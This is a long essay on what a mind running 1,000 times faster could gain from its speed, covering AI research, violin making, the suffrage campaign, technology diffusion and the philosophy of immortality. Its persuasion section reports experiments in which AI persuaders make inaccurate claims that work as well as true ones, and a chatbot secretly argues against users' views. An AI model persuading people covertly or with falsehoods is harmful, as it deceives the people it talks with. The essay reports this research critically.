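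The twelvefold figure is the weakest part of this estimate. In May 2026, METR criticised an earlier Anthropic survey of how staff used its models, partly because the sample was small and partly because earlier research had shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. If the true speedup is fourfold instead of twelvefold, r could be zero or higher.

A finding by METR is another reason to doubt the lowest values of r. At r = −0.8, no amount of thinking could raise output by more than a factor of 2.4, so Anthropic would already be close to its limit. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

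At r = −0.2, a laboratory whose researchers thought 1,000 times faster would make about ten times as much progress with the same number of experiments. A year's progress would then take about five weeks, which would feel like a century to a kilo-em. At r = 0, the laboratory would make 32 times as much progress. Nobody has measured anything close to a thousandfold speedup, so r could turn out lower once researchers had thought through everything they could learn from their experiments.

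## Craft and other skills of the hand

A fast mind could speed up very little of violin making. The maker has to guide a tool by hand for weeks, whereas an AI researcher can start a training run and think about something else. The maker then has to wait months while the wood darkens and the varnish hardens.

### From dry wood to a finished instrument

Violin makers use spruce for the front and usually maple for the rest of the body. According to Johnson String's *How Violin Makers Create the Instruments*, the wood should have aged for at least five years, because it vibrates better as it dries.

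John Dilworth Violins' *Construction step-by-step* describes how a violin maker builds an instrument. The maker draws the instrument, builds a mould from the drawing, and bends thin strips of wood over a heated former to make the sides. The maker then saws out the front and back, carves the outside of each into an arch, and hollows out the inside. The back ends up about 5 millimetres thick in the centre and 2.5 at the edges. Next, the maker cuts the soundholes, closes the body, and carves and fits the neck. The strings go on after the varnish has hardened.

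| Stage | Calendar time | What sets the pace | Subjective years for a kilo-em |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasoning the wood | At least 5 years | The wood | 5,000 |
| Building the body and neck | About 200 hours | The maker's hands and judgement | 23 |
| Darkening the bare wood | 3 months | The wood | 250 |
| Applying the varnish | About a month | The varnish | 83 |
| Letting the varnish harden | 2 to 4 weeks | The varnish | 38 to 77 |
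| Polishing and setting up | About 15 hours | The maker's hands and judgement | 1.7 |

The three months are for a "suntan", as Johnson String's *How A Violin Maker Creates the Instrument* calls it, in a box fitted with ultraviolet lamps. The hours of work and the varnishing times are typical of an experienced amateur, and professionals' times vary. The varnish can also be slow to prepare. One recipe calls for cooking fir sap for 250 hours, which a kilo-em would experience as more than 28 years.

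Much of the thinking in violin making comes before the first cut. In *Making a violin*, from The Shed, a maker describes spending many hours looking at seasoned wood, tapping it and wondering which pieces to use. More thinking comes near the end of the carving. The final thickness depends on how strong and responsive each piece of wood is, so the maker has to scrape a little, test the plate and scrape again.

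Suppose a violin maker spends 50 of the 200 hours of building thinking. A kilo-em would do that thinking in three minutes. For a maker who works eight hours a day, that would save about six days of the five and a half months between the first cut and the finished violin, or less than 4%.

Many players believe that a new violin also needs months of playing before it sounds its best. Ra Inta, John Smith and Joe Wolfe tested this in Australia with two violins made from the same trees. A professional played one regularly while a museum kept the other. After three years, players and listeners found no significant difference between the two violins, so the months of playing may be unnecessary.

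Gardening involves even more waiting. If tomatoes take 20 weeks from seed to fruit and the gardener spends two hours a week on them, the work takes up just over 1% of that time. A kilo-em would experience the 20 weeks as more than 380 years.

### Shortening the waits

Violin makers have shortened the wait for varnish to dry. The retailer Simply for Strings says each coat needs a week, and that the old Italian masters hung their violins out of the window. Some makers now use ultraviolet cabinets, which can cut the time to about three days.

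Makers also work on one violin while another dries. A fact sheet from Oklahoma State University estimates that a typical maker produces five or six a year. Someone who finished each violin before starting the next would make only two. Few makers wait five years for wood, because they can buy it already aged from a dealer.

A kiln can dry ordinary timber in weeks, but instrument makers prefer wood that has dried naturally for years. *Aging of Wood for Musical Instruments* describes experiments that aged spruce and maple artificially with heat and ultraviolet light. The wood had already dried naturally for three or ten years, so the experiments could not show whether makers can skip natural drying.

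Chemical treatment might substitute for some of the time that wood takes to age. *Materials Engineering of Violin Soundboards by Stradivari and Guarneri* argues that age alone cannot explain these two makers' reputation, since thousands of other master violins from the same period never became as popular with soloists. Its analysis suggests that the two makers' wood was treated with chemicals such as alum and salt. In a blind test that Claudia Fritz and colleagues published in 2014, six out of ten soloists chose a new violin over famous old Italian ones. A fast mind that wanted a superb violin would therefore do better to look for a good recipe than to wait 300 years, although it would still have to test the recipe on real wood.

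### Learning with the hand

In *The textility of making* (2009), the anthropologist Tim Ingold rejects the idea that makers simply impose a finished design on passive material. His example is a woodsman splitting timber, whose axe enters the grain and follows a line that formed as the tree grew. A violin maker does something similar with a gouge. If the blade starts to dig in against the grain, the resistance rises, the sound changes, and the maker alters the angle a tenth or two of a second later. After thousands of such corrections, the maker begins to adjust before the wood tears.

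Expertise in a craft requires thousands of hours of practice or apprenticeship, according to a Manhattan Institute review of sociologist Richard Sennett's book *The Craftsman*. At human speed, 5,000 hours is about two and a half years of full-time work. A kilo-em that stayed at full speed would experience those hours as 570 years.

To a kilo-em with a full-sized body, each one-second stroke would seem to last about 17 minutes. A blade that travels ten centimetres in that second would seem to move at six millimetres a minute, slower than the tip of a kitchen clock's minute hand. If the blade began to dig in, the kilo-em would have more than a minute and a half to think in the tenth of a second before a person could react. But its arm would be as heavy as a person's, so the correction would still take a noticeable fraction of a second to reach the wood.

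The kilo-em would also be unable to hear a violin string or the ring of a tapped piece of spruce. The violin's A string vibrates 440 times a second, which for a kilo-em is once every 2.3 seconds, and people cannot hear anything slower than about 20 vibrations a second as a note. The kilo-em would have to record the sounds and play them back 1,000 times faster.

A kilo-em would have so much time to study each stroke that it might need far fewer strokes to become skilled. But some of what a maker knows is hard to learn by reflection. *The Craftsman*, another review of Sennett's book of the same name, retells a story by the Chinese philosopher Zhuangzi in which a wheelwright tells a duke that manuals are worthless, because the right pace for making a wheel comes only with practice. A kilo-em could measure that pace and keep to it exactly, but this would be a different skill from the wheelwright's,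 even if the wheels were just as good.

### Is it still the same activity?

Correspondence chess is one reason to think so. Its players may take days over each move, but they follow the same rules as players in a three-minute game, and nobody doubts that they are playing chess. Similarly, a kilo-em carver would make the same cuts as a slower carver, in the same wood, and correct them for the same reasons.

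Music suggests that a craft could lose its rhythm if it were slowed down enough. If an orchestra played a three-minute song 1,000 times more slowly, it would take 50 hours and nobody would recognise the tune. Sennett, quoted in Bookforum, describes craft as a dialogue between practice and thinking that settles into habits, and says these habits set up a rhythm between solving problems and finding them. A person can carve by habit because each stroke is over before there is time to deliberate, whereas a kilo-em, thinking 1,000 times faster, would have time to deliberate over every millimetre.

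The music comparison better describes what makers enjoy, while the chess comparison better describes what they produce. A kilo-em at full speed could therefore make a violin, but one who loves the feel of carving would probably not get that feeling at that speed. The simplest remedy is to slow down to human speed while carving. A tiny body would also restore the rhythm of carving, but not on a full-sized violin.

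Another option is a virtual workshop where simulated wood responds at the em's pace. The 200 hours of building would take 12 minutes of calendar time. The em could also choose how long the simulated wood took to season, or skip the seasoning, so it would have to decide whether the wait was worth keeping.

### The violin and the work

In Book 6 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguishes making from doing and defines skill as a disposition to make things with true reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Episteme and Techne* illustrates the difference with a builder, who works to produce a house that is separate from the work, and a flute player, who typically produces nothing further and plays for the sake of playing. For Aristotle, the value of a craft lies in what it produces.

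On this view, the wait is only a drawback. If a chemical treatment could give spruce in a week the qualities it now gains in five years, a maker would lose nothing by using it. Makers' behaviour partly supports this. They buy wood that someone else has seasoned and dry their varnish under lamps, and few people would say they have missed part of the craft. The skill also survives, because a maker still has to judge and carve the wood.

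Amateurs often care about more than the product. A beginner may spend 300 hours making a first violin when they could earn enough to buy a better one in far less time. For them, carving is partly an end in itself, as playing is for the flute player. We can use Aristotle's distinction between activities done for a product and those done for their own sake to work out what follows from each aim, but not to decide which aim a maker should have.

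The philosopher Kieran Setiya draws a similar distinction between telic and atelic activities. A telic activity, such as walking home, ends when it reaches its goal. A person can stop an atelic activity, such as going for a stroll, but cannot complete it. Setiya's examples of atelic activities in MIT News' *How philosophy can solve your midlife crisis* include reading, parenting and spending time with friends. He worries that people who care only about telic activities are always working to finish the things that give their lives meaning. His remedy is to value the atelic activity within each project. A violin maker, for example, could value working with wood, which is atelic, as well as finishing a particular violin.

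The years of seasoning have little value to someone who wants the violin, because they delay it, or to someone who values woodworking, because they involve hardly any. The woodworking itself takes a person 200 hours, which a kilo-em at full speed would experience as 23 years. If woodworking is worthwhile in itself, the kilo-em has gained something from its slow body, provided that carving at that speed is still carving. That question matters much less to someone who only wants the violin.

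In *Against Seizing the Day*, Antti Kauppinen objects that an atelic activity, one with no built-in endpoint, gets its meaning from the telic, or goal-directed, project it belongs to. An accountant who does complex mathematics to swindle pensioners cannot make the work meaningful by concentrating on the mathematics. If Kauppinen is right, the 23 years of carving are meaningful only if the violin is worth making. But his argument is about what makes a life meaningful, and a maker could still enjoy carving a violin that nobody needed.

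Kauppinen also describes projects that aim to keep something good going, such as a friendship or a well-governed country. Gardening fits this better than violin making. A garden is never finished, and Ingold remarks that the gardener must struggle to stop it from becoming a jungle. Much of gardening is watching the plants through a season and responding to them, and removing the season would remove that too.

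### Difficulty and idle time

The philosopher Gwen Bradford gives a good reason to value slow, difficult work. She defines an achievement as a difficult process that competently causes a product. Competence rules out flukes, such as a hole in one made by a bird dropping the ball into the hole. She argues that difficulty is valuable because it exercises the will. In *Failure*, Bradford points out that climbing Mount Everest is an achievement but riding to the top in a helicopter is not, although both end in the same place. She adds that piloting the helicopter there would be an achievement, since it is extremely hard and had been done only once when she wrote.

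A faster way of making a violin could lose something even if the violin turned out just as well. If a machine carved the instrument at the press of a button, the person who pressed the button would have achieved very little, though the engineer who designed the machine might have achieved a great deal. This supports the view that patience with a resistant material is part of what makes craft worthwhile. Sennett agrees, and calls the slowness of craft a source of satisfaction because it gives people time to absorb a skill and to reflect.

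However, Bradford's account gives little value to waiting. Hasko von Kriegstein's *Review of Gwen Bradford* (2016) explains that she counts only effort above a certain intensity. Otherwise, a task needing slight effort for a very long time could be more difficult than one needing an hour of intense effort. Leaving spruce in a shed for five years takes almost no effort, so it adds nothing to the achievement. Sennett's reasons don't give waiting much value either, because a kilo-em already has 17 minutes to reflect during each stroke.

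A kilo-em that stayed awake at full speed might find 5,000 years of waiting intensely hard, which by Bradford's measure could make its violin a greater achievement than a human's. Patrick Hassan (2015), in *Gwen Bradford, Achievement*, gives a reason to doubt this by separating the difficulty that belongs to a task from obstacles that merely get in the way. Weightlifters make their sport harder by adding weight to the bar, but they would gain no extra credit for numbing their fingers. The grain of the maple is part of the task's difficulty, like the weight on the bar. The boredom of the wait is more like numb fingers, because it comes from the kilo-em's own speed and could be avoided by slowing down.

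Bradford's account may also undervalue the carving. Von Kriegstein asks how it applies to people so absorbed in a task that they make enormous efforts without having to force themselves. Many makers value this absorption. If effort means overcoming inner resistance, then on this account a master who carves with ease achieves less than a beginner who struggles, even though the master's hours at the bench may be better.

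A kilo-em that cares about craft therefore has good reason to keep the carving, preferably at human speed, but little reason to keep the seasoning. Some people might still want wood that had really aged for five years, just as some whisky drinkers might refuse a perfect copy of a 12-year-old malt made in a week. Such people value the object's history, which the kilo-em could provide without being awake while the wood aged.

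## Political action and the pace of other people

In politics, most of the waiting is for other people. A campaigner can draft a law in thought alone, but voters and officials have to hear about it, argue about it and decide. People can change their minds much faster than wood dries, so a fast mind might save more time in a political campaign than in violin making.

### Max More's argument

In 1993, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that people would create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He called this the Singularity and thought it might transform the world within months or even days. The philosopher Max More replied in 1998 that he doubted two of Vinge's assumptions.

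Max More doubted that human-level AI would quickly lead to far more intelligent minds. He agreed that engineers who had built a human-level mind could easily speed it up. But he thought the faster mind would still have a limited imagination and struggle with long chains of reasoning. It would also have to wait for experiments and win the cooperation of slower minds.

The other assumption was that a superhuman mind would change everything within weeks, an idea More thought came more easily to computer scientists than to economists. He argued that a superintelligence would need money and help from people and companies, so it would mostly have to work at their slower pace while gradually speeding them up. He pointed out that companies had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work.

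Max More conceded that purely intellectual advances might depend less on the rest of the world, and that physical changes could come quickly if advanced nanotechnology and robots already existed. He thought a few fast minds would make little difference, but that millions working together could bring very rapid improvements. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", in which progress accelerates without a sudden break.

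His argument is stronger for politics than for business. Millions of kilo-ems could start their own companies and trade with each other instead of waiting for existing companies to reorganise. But changing a country's laws requires the agreement of the people who already hold power.

### Votes for women

In July 1848, about 300 people met in Seneca Falls, New York, to discuss women's rights, and 100 of them signed a declaration calling for women to have the vote. In August 1920, the Nineteenth Amendment to the US Constitution barred federal and state governments from denying anyone the vote because of their sex. Only one of the signers, Charlotte Woodward, was still alive. Southern states still kept most Black women from voting until the 1960s.

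| Stage | Dates | Calendar years | Subjective years for a kilo-em |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the Seneca Falls meeting to the introduction of the amendment's final wording | July 1848 to January 1878 | 29.5 | 29,500 |
| From its introduction to approval by Congress | January 1878 to June 1919 | 41.4 | 41,400 |
| Approval by the states | June 1919 to August 1920 | 1.2 | 1,200 |

Faster drafting would have saved almost no time, since Congress took 41 years to pass a single sentence whose wording never changed. Campaigners spent the 72 years persuading people, building organisations and following legal procedures, while younger voters gradually replaced older ones. These processes overlapped, so the years can't be divided exactly among them, but the campaign's history suggests which delays a kilo-em could have shortened.

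**Persuasion.** Suffragists had many of their main arguments by 1848, but they still had to persuade one electorate after another. Carrie Chapman Catt, who led the largest suffrage organisation, and Nettie Rogers Shuler counted 56 state referendums and 480 campaigns to get state legislatures to hold them. Over time, suffragists increasingly emphasised the practical good women voters could do. A kilo-em might have thought of this message between two speeches, but it would have had to try it on real audiences. Some opponents, such as brewers who feared that women would vote to ban alcohol, were unlikely to accept any argument.

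**Organisation.** In 1869 the movement split, largely over whether to support the Fifteenth Amendment, which protected Black men's right to vote but not women's. The two sides reunited in 1890, and their joint organisation grew from about 13,000 members in 1893 to about two million in 1917. A kilo-em could have planned the whole campaign, written personally to every member, and perhaps found terms for reuniting the two sides years sooner. But the members would still have needed time to raise money, recruit their neighbours and learn to trust each other.

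**Legal procedure.** An amendment needs the support of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. If simple majorities had been enough, the same votes would have carried the amendment through Congress in October 1918, eight months earlier. Ratification would have taken 25 states instead of 36, saving another seven months. The thresholds directly added only about 15 months, although they may also have discouraged Congress from acting sooner.

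State procedures also limited how soon campaigners could try again. In New York, two successive legislatures had to approve a constitutional amendment before voters could decide on it. Men there rejected women's suffrage in 1915, and the next vote came two years later. A kilo-em would have experienced that wait as 2,000 years.

**Generational change.** In those two years, support among New York's voters rose from 43% to 54%. If men voted for 40 years on average, only about 5% of the electorate would have changed between the two votes. Even if every new voter was a supporter who replaced an opponent, support would have risen by only about 5 points, so many men must have changed their minds. Women's work during the First World War probably helped, as did the decision by Tammany Hall, the Democratic organisation that dominated New York City, to stop opposing suffrage. Over the full 72 years,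 though, younger men replaced nearly the entire electorate, and nobody knows how many of the older men would have changed their minds.

New Zealand's experience suggests that the American campaign could have been much shorter. Women there began to organise nationally in 1885 and won the vote in 1893. But New Zealand was small, its Parliament could change the law with a single act, and its campaigners could borrow arguments that Americans had already developed. A kilo-em in the United States might have saved several decades, but it could hardly have finished in months. Only a third of senators face election every two years, so even if voters had changed their minds overnight, they might still have needed years to replace enough senators.

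### What one conversation can do

Recent experiments with AI show how quickly a very skilled persuader can change opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, without being told which, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

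| Persuader | Number of people | Increase in agreement, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen people | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Debaters who returned for coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI, in the first two experiments | – | 13.9 |

The debaters included four world champions, who had researched the issues and competed for cash prizes. The AI's advantage seems to have come from its speed. It wrote replies of about 294 words in less than a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it did no better than the coached debaters. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation at full speed and 12 when limited. Groups of persuaders that made more claims changed opinions more, and inaccurate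 claims seemed to work about as well as accurate ones.

A kilo-em could write as fast as the AI, but writing even faster would help it very little, because a person takes more than a minute to read 294 words. It could instead use its speed to think, since at the debaters' pace it would have a full subjective day to plan each reply. The experiment did not test how much this would help, because the researchers delayed the AI's messages instead of giving the AI longer to think.

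When 2,782 participants answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

A persuader also needs the other person's attention. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of secret argument shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, while the single open conversation shifted it by 21 points. The secret persuader probably had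 few chances to make its case. A mind 1,000 times faster would have experienced the eight weeks as 153 years, but it would have had no more chances.

In New York's 1915 referendum, about 97,500 men would have had to switch sides for suffrage to tie. If each open conversation had a 21% chance of winning a vote, campaigners would have needed about 464,000 conversations. A kilo-em that held 1,000 conversations at once, each lasting 14 minutes, could finish in four and a half days. The difficulty would be getting 464,000 opponents to take part, and then keeping the votes it won until polling day.

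Real campaigns have struggled to get people to reply. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that only 1.7% of the voters one campaign targeted with chatbots in the 2026 US midterms replied. Even if everyone who replied had moved by 14 points, as in the experiments, the average shift across all targeted voters would have been about a quarter of a point. Tadepalli also notes that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising and then did worse than the polls had predicted. That is weaker evidence, because an advertisement is not a conversation and many other things affect an election.

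### From opinion to action

Someone who has changed their mind may still do nothing about it. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models encourage people to sign real petitions. Their two experiments involved 14,779 British adults and conversations of about seven minutes. The AI raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

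However, the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions, but it produced the fewest signatures of the eight strategies in the second experiment. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. A campaign therefore has to both persuade people and get supporters to act, and being good at one doesn't guarantee being good at the other.

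Signing a petition is a very small action, but the suffragists needed volunteers who would work for years and legislators who would risk their seats. In August 1920 the Nineteenth Amendment passed the Tennessee legislature, and became law, only because 24-year-old Harry Burn changed his vote after his mother wrote to him. Her letter was enough because 35 other states had already ratified the amendment.

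### How inventions spread

People also have to accept a new invention before it can change how they live. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, divides this process into four stages. Invention produces new AI methods, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or company's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which may require companies, customs and laws to change.

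Faster thinking helps most with invention. Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to be slow, especially where mistakes could endanger people. In a later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. Their example is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology even though everyone can see how costly this is.

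Some of these delays also slow invention. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss how the makers of self-driving cars need to learn from failures on real roads and have to wait for those failures to happen. People may also not want to be test subjects. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* takes the argument to mean that each round of progress has to wait until people widely use the results of the last one.

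*AI is Not Normal Technology* makes the fair objection that AI may not keep behaving like earlier technologies, even if its effects arrive gradually at first. A company run by kilo-ems could train its own staff and redesign its own procedures in hours, and slower competitors would have to copy it or lose their customers. Second Thoughts also mentions that a mind with very good general skills might be able to enter a new field without much feedback from the real world.

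The reply works less well where people outside the company have to give permission. *Why I think AI take off is relatively slow* argues that human bottlenecks become more important as AI becomes more productive. If AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, for example, they would all have to go through the same regulator. The essay adds that slowly improving sectors tend to become a larger part of the economy, and that much of the US economy is already in sectors that will not adopt AI quickly.

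### Delays that serve a purpose

Not every delay of this kind is an inefficiency for reformers to remove. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, criticise writers who imagine that advanced AI will dissolve human institutions as if they were waste. Some delays are waste, though, and one way to recognise them is to ask what people would lose if the same decision came sooner.

US presidents used to take office in March, four months after the election, which made sense when travel was slow. In 1933 a constitutional amendment moved the date to January, and voters lost nothing. By contrast, the delay in New York's rule about two legislatures gave voters an election in which to remove legislators who had approved a change they disliked. Holding both votes on the same afternoon would have made the rule pointless.

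Deliberation also takes time. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. In the experiments with debaters, participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up. A vote held straight after those conversations would have reflected a shift of about 13 points, most of which disappeared within a year. Some of that fading may have been forgetting, but a delay between hearing an argument and voting at least gives people time to check it and listen to the other side.

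Suppose a kilo-em works out a better tax system for a town in an afternoon, and the law gives residents 60 days to comment. The kilo-em would experience those 60 days as 164 years. If the comments are only meant to catch mistakes, the kilo-em could probably find most of the mistakes itself, and the town could shorten the wait. But if residents have a right to decide how the town taxes them, they need time to understand the plan, however good it is. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan asks whether legitimacy comes from procedures or from competence. A fast mind could save much more time if legitimacy came from competence.

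The suffrage campaign shows why not every delay should be defended as a form of consent. Only men could vote in most of the state referendums, so while suffragists waited for men to agree, women lived under laws they had no vote on. Giving some people time to consider a change can prolong an injustice to others, who may have no say in how long the delay lasts.

Fixed terms of office would cause a different problem if a kilo-em were elected. A US president serves four years so that the government has time to act and voters can judge the results. A kilo-em president would age 19 years in the first week and 4,000 years by the end of the term, and might become very different from the person voters chose. A term of four subjective years would last only 35 hours, and no human electorate could hold elections that often. The president could avoid the problem by running at human speed while in office.

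## Whether the remaining projects can fill a fast life

A kilo-em that has to wait for an election or a drug trial can work on something else in the meantime. How much it gains from its speed then depends on how much other work it has and how long that work stays worth doing.

### How many projects a fast mind needs

Suppose every project needs thinking time C and waiting time W, and the mind turns to another project whenever it has to wait. The thinking takes C/k, and the whole project takes C/k + W. To stay busy, the mind needs N projects at once, enough for their thinking to fill that period:

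N × C/k = C/k + W, so N = 1 + kW/C.

If C and W are equal, an ordinary person needs two projects and a kilo-em needs 1,001. Many real projects involve far more waiting than thinking, which raises the number.

| Project | Thinking | Waiting | Projects a person needs | Projects a kilo-em needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A novel, with an editor's comments on three drafts | 1 year | 18 weeks | 1.3 | 350 |
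| A change to an AI training method | 3 days | 1 week | 3.3 | 2,300 |
| An 18-month lawsuit | 5 weeks | 73 weeks | 16 | 15,000 |
| The Moderna vaccine | 2 days | 340 days | 171 | 170,000 |

A human lawyer can find 16 cases, but a kilo-em would have trouble finding 15,000, because each one needs a client, an opponent and time in court. Suppose only ten projects a year are available to a kilo-em, and each takes a subjective year of thinking and a calendar year of waiting. The thinking would fill ten of the 1,000 subjective years the kilo-em lives in each calendar year, or 1% of its time. A mind ten times faster than a person could do the same thinking by spending its whole life on it, so a faster mind would get no extra work from these projects.

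The kilo-em could put more thought into each project. If it spent a subjective century planning each experiment, ten experiments per calendar year would keep it fully occupied. Some of that planning would help, since a well-chosen experiment can replace several poor ones, but the ninety-ninth year of planning would probably add very little.

A kilo-em has to spend the other 99% of its time on purely cognitive work such as mathematics, on company or leisure, or doing nothing. Its companions would have to be fast too, because if a human friend took ten seconds to answer a question, the wait would feel like almost three hours to the kilo-em.

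### Running out of reasons to live

The best-known argument that a life can go on too long comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams's essay *The Makropulos Case* (1973). Its title refers to a play by Karel Čapek about Elina Makropulos, whose father tried out an elixir of life on her. By Williams's account, she has been 42 for 300 years, is bored and cold, and refuses to take the elixir again. A kilo-em would live through 300 years in 110 days.

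Williams's argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of desire, which John Martin Fischer and Benjamin Mitchell-Yellin (2014) explain in *Immortality and Boredom*. A conditional desire applies only if the person goes on living. For example, someone who wants to die may still want pain relief for as long as they are alive. A categorical desire, such as the desire to finish a book, gives a person a reason to go on living. Williams thinks that a person's character limits what can matter to them, so a long enough life would use up all their categorical desires. They might find new ones if their character changed, but he doubts that they would still be the same person.

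Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin think it implausible that everybody would run out, especially after only 300 years. Fischer had already argued in 1994 that although people stop wanting some pleasures, they can enjoy others, such as good food, music and sex, again and again. He and Mitchell-Yellin quote Corliss Lamont, who had been drinking water for 62 years and still loved it.

Repeatable pleasures need to be spread out over time, as Against Professional Philosophy (2020) notes in its summary of Fischer's argument. A kilo-em could space its virtual meals and music however it liked, but pleasures that depend on the outside world would come too rarely. A weekly letter from a human friend would arrive every 19 subjective years, and spring would come every thousand.

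### A library that grows slowly

Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin argue that immortals would not run out of projects, because new ones would keep appearing. They suggest that people who expect otherwise are picturing a library with a fixed number of books. By the time an immortal reader had finished every interesting novel on a list, authors would have written more. New diseases would also appear before doctors had cured all the old ones.

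This reply is much weaker for a fast mind, because new books and diseases arrive k times more slowly in subjective time. Suppose a library holds a million good books, authors add 10,000 a year, and a reader finishes 100 per subjective year. An ordinary person would fall further behind every year. A kilo-em would read 100,000 books a year, so it would catch up in 11 years, or about 11,000 subjective years. After that, only ten new books would appear per subjective year.

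Other fast minds could solve this problem. A hundred kilo-em authors who each wrote one good book per subjective year would produce 100,000 books per calendar year, enough to supply the reader indefinitely. They could also provide conversation and friendship. But they could not make new diseases appear sooner, or get the results of a ten-year experiment in less than ten years.

The philosopher Shelly Kagan, whom Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin quote, doubts that a steady supply would be enough. He imagines someone who has done mathematics for a thousand or a million years, meets an unsolved problem and no longer cares. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin answer that people who spread out their activities need not lose the joy of mathematics, and that people get more than information from a novel or a painting. Spreading out activities would help a kilo-em less than a person, though. Someone who is tired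 of mathematics can spend a month in a laboratory, but a kilo-em would spend most of its month there waiting.

A mind might also keep its desires but lose the energy to act on them. The philosopher Todd May argues that immortals would feel less urgency, since they could always do things later. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin reply that people who never aged or fell ill could still die in accidents, after 5,775 years on average by one researcher's estimate. This reply is also weaker for faster minds. If accidents destroyed a kilo-em's hardware as often as they killed such people, the kilo-em would live an average of 5.8 million subjective years. Hanson's ems would have more reason to hurry, because he expects their careers to end after a few subjective centuries.

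### Wanting one thing for a thousand years

A slow world also helps a mind that might run out of projects, because it makes each project last longer. A researcher who wants to know whether a drug works has a reason to stay alive until the trial ends. If the trial takes five years, a kilo-em would have that reason for 5,000 subjective years, many times the length of Elina Makropulos's life.

This advantage exactly offsets the shortage of new projects, at least in number. If ten experiments start every year and each takes a year, a kilo-em starts one every 100 subjective years but waits 1,000 for each result. It therefore always has about ten results to look forward to, as a much slower mind with the same experiments would.

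However, looking forward to a result does not fill the time before it arrives. The kilo-em could learn the result just as well by slowing down until the experiment ended, so wanting to know it is a reason to be alive on that date, but not to live through the thousand years before it.

The desire might not last that long anyway. Charlotte Woodward's 72-year wait for the Nineteenth Amendment is about as long as anyone has wanted a political change and then seen it. A kilo-em would live through 72 years in 26 days. If H is the subjective time in which half of all such desires fade, and they keep fading at the same rate, the share that survives a wait of W is

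2^(−kW/H).

If desires have a half-life, H, of 100 subjective years, only one in 1,024 would survive a kilo-em's wait for a year-long experiment, which lasts 1,000 subjective years. For half of them to survive, H would have to be 1,000 years. These figures assume that desires fade at a steady rate, which is a guess. A desire that has already lasted for centuries may be unusually strong, and friends who share it could help to keep it alive.

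Broad desires should fill a fast life better than narrow ones. The desire to understand the universe might never run out, according to 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020). A scientist with that desire could stop thinking about one experiment for centuries and still be glad of the result. The article also mentions a suggestion that people might regain a desire by forgetting that they had satisfied it. This would work well for rereading a novel but badly for an experiment, because a researcher who had forgotten the question would get little from the answer.

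If the desire does survive, other people may have a special reason to satisfy it. Bostrom (2006) argues in *Desire, time and ethical weight* that a desire's duration should be measured in subjective time and that longer-lasting desires have greater ethical weight. Suppose a person and a kilo-em both joined the waiting list for a telescope a year ago. The kilo-em has wanted its turn for 1,000 subjective years, so on Bostrom's view its desire would have more weight if nothing else differed. Fast minds would then have a claim to go first in almost every queue.

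### Goals of one's own

Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024) asks what people would live for if machines could do everything better. As the philosopher Matthew Hammerton explains in a review (2024), Bostrom distinguishes the problem of "shallow redundancy", in which machines take over people's jobs, from that of "deep redundancy", in which even private efforts lose their point because a machine could make someone fit while they slept or put knowledge directly into their brain.

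A kilo-em in a world like ours would still have diseases to cure and reactors to build. Its help would matter, but it would have few opportunities to work on them.

Some of Bostrom's remedies would still help fill the time between those opportunities. One is what he calls artificial purpose, which he illustrates with golf in *The path to utopia* (2024), a Clearer Thinking podcast interview. A golfer could carry the ball to each hole, but the game exists only because players accept a rule that they must use a club. Fast minds could invent such goals in virtual worlds and pursue them without waiting for the physical world.

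Another remedy is for people to give each other purposes. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* gives the example of one person pledging to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climb would make a real difference. The reviewer finds this a little gimmicky, and also doubts that sport would stay exciting if science could predict the winners. Greater speed would not make the winners predictable, because two equally fast chess players could be as unsure of the result as two human players.

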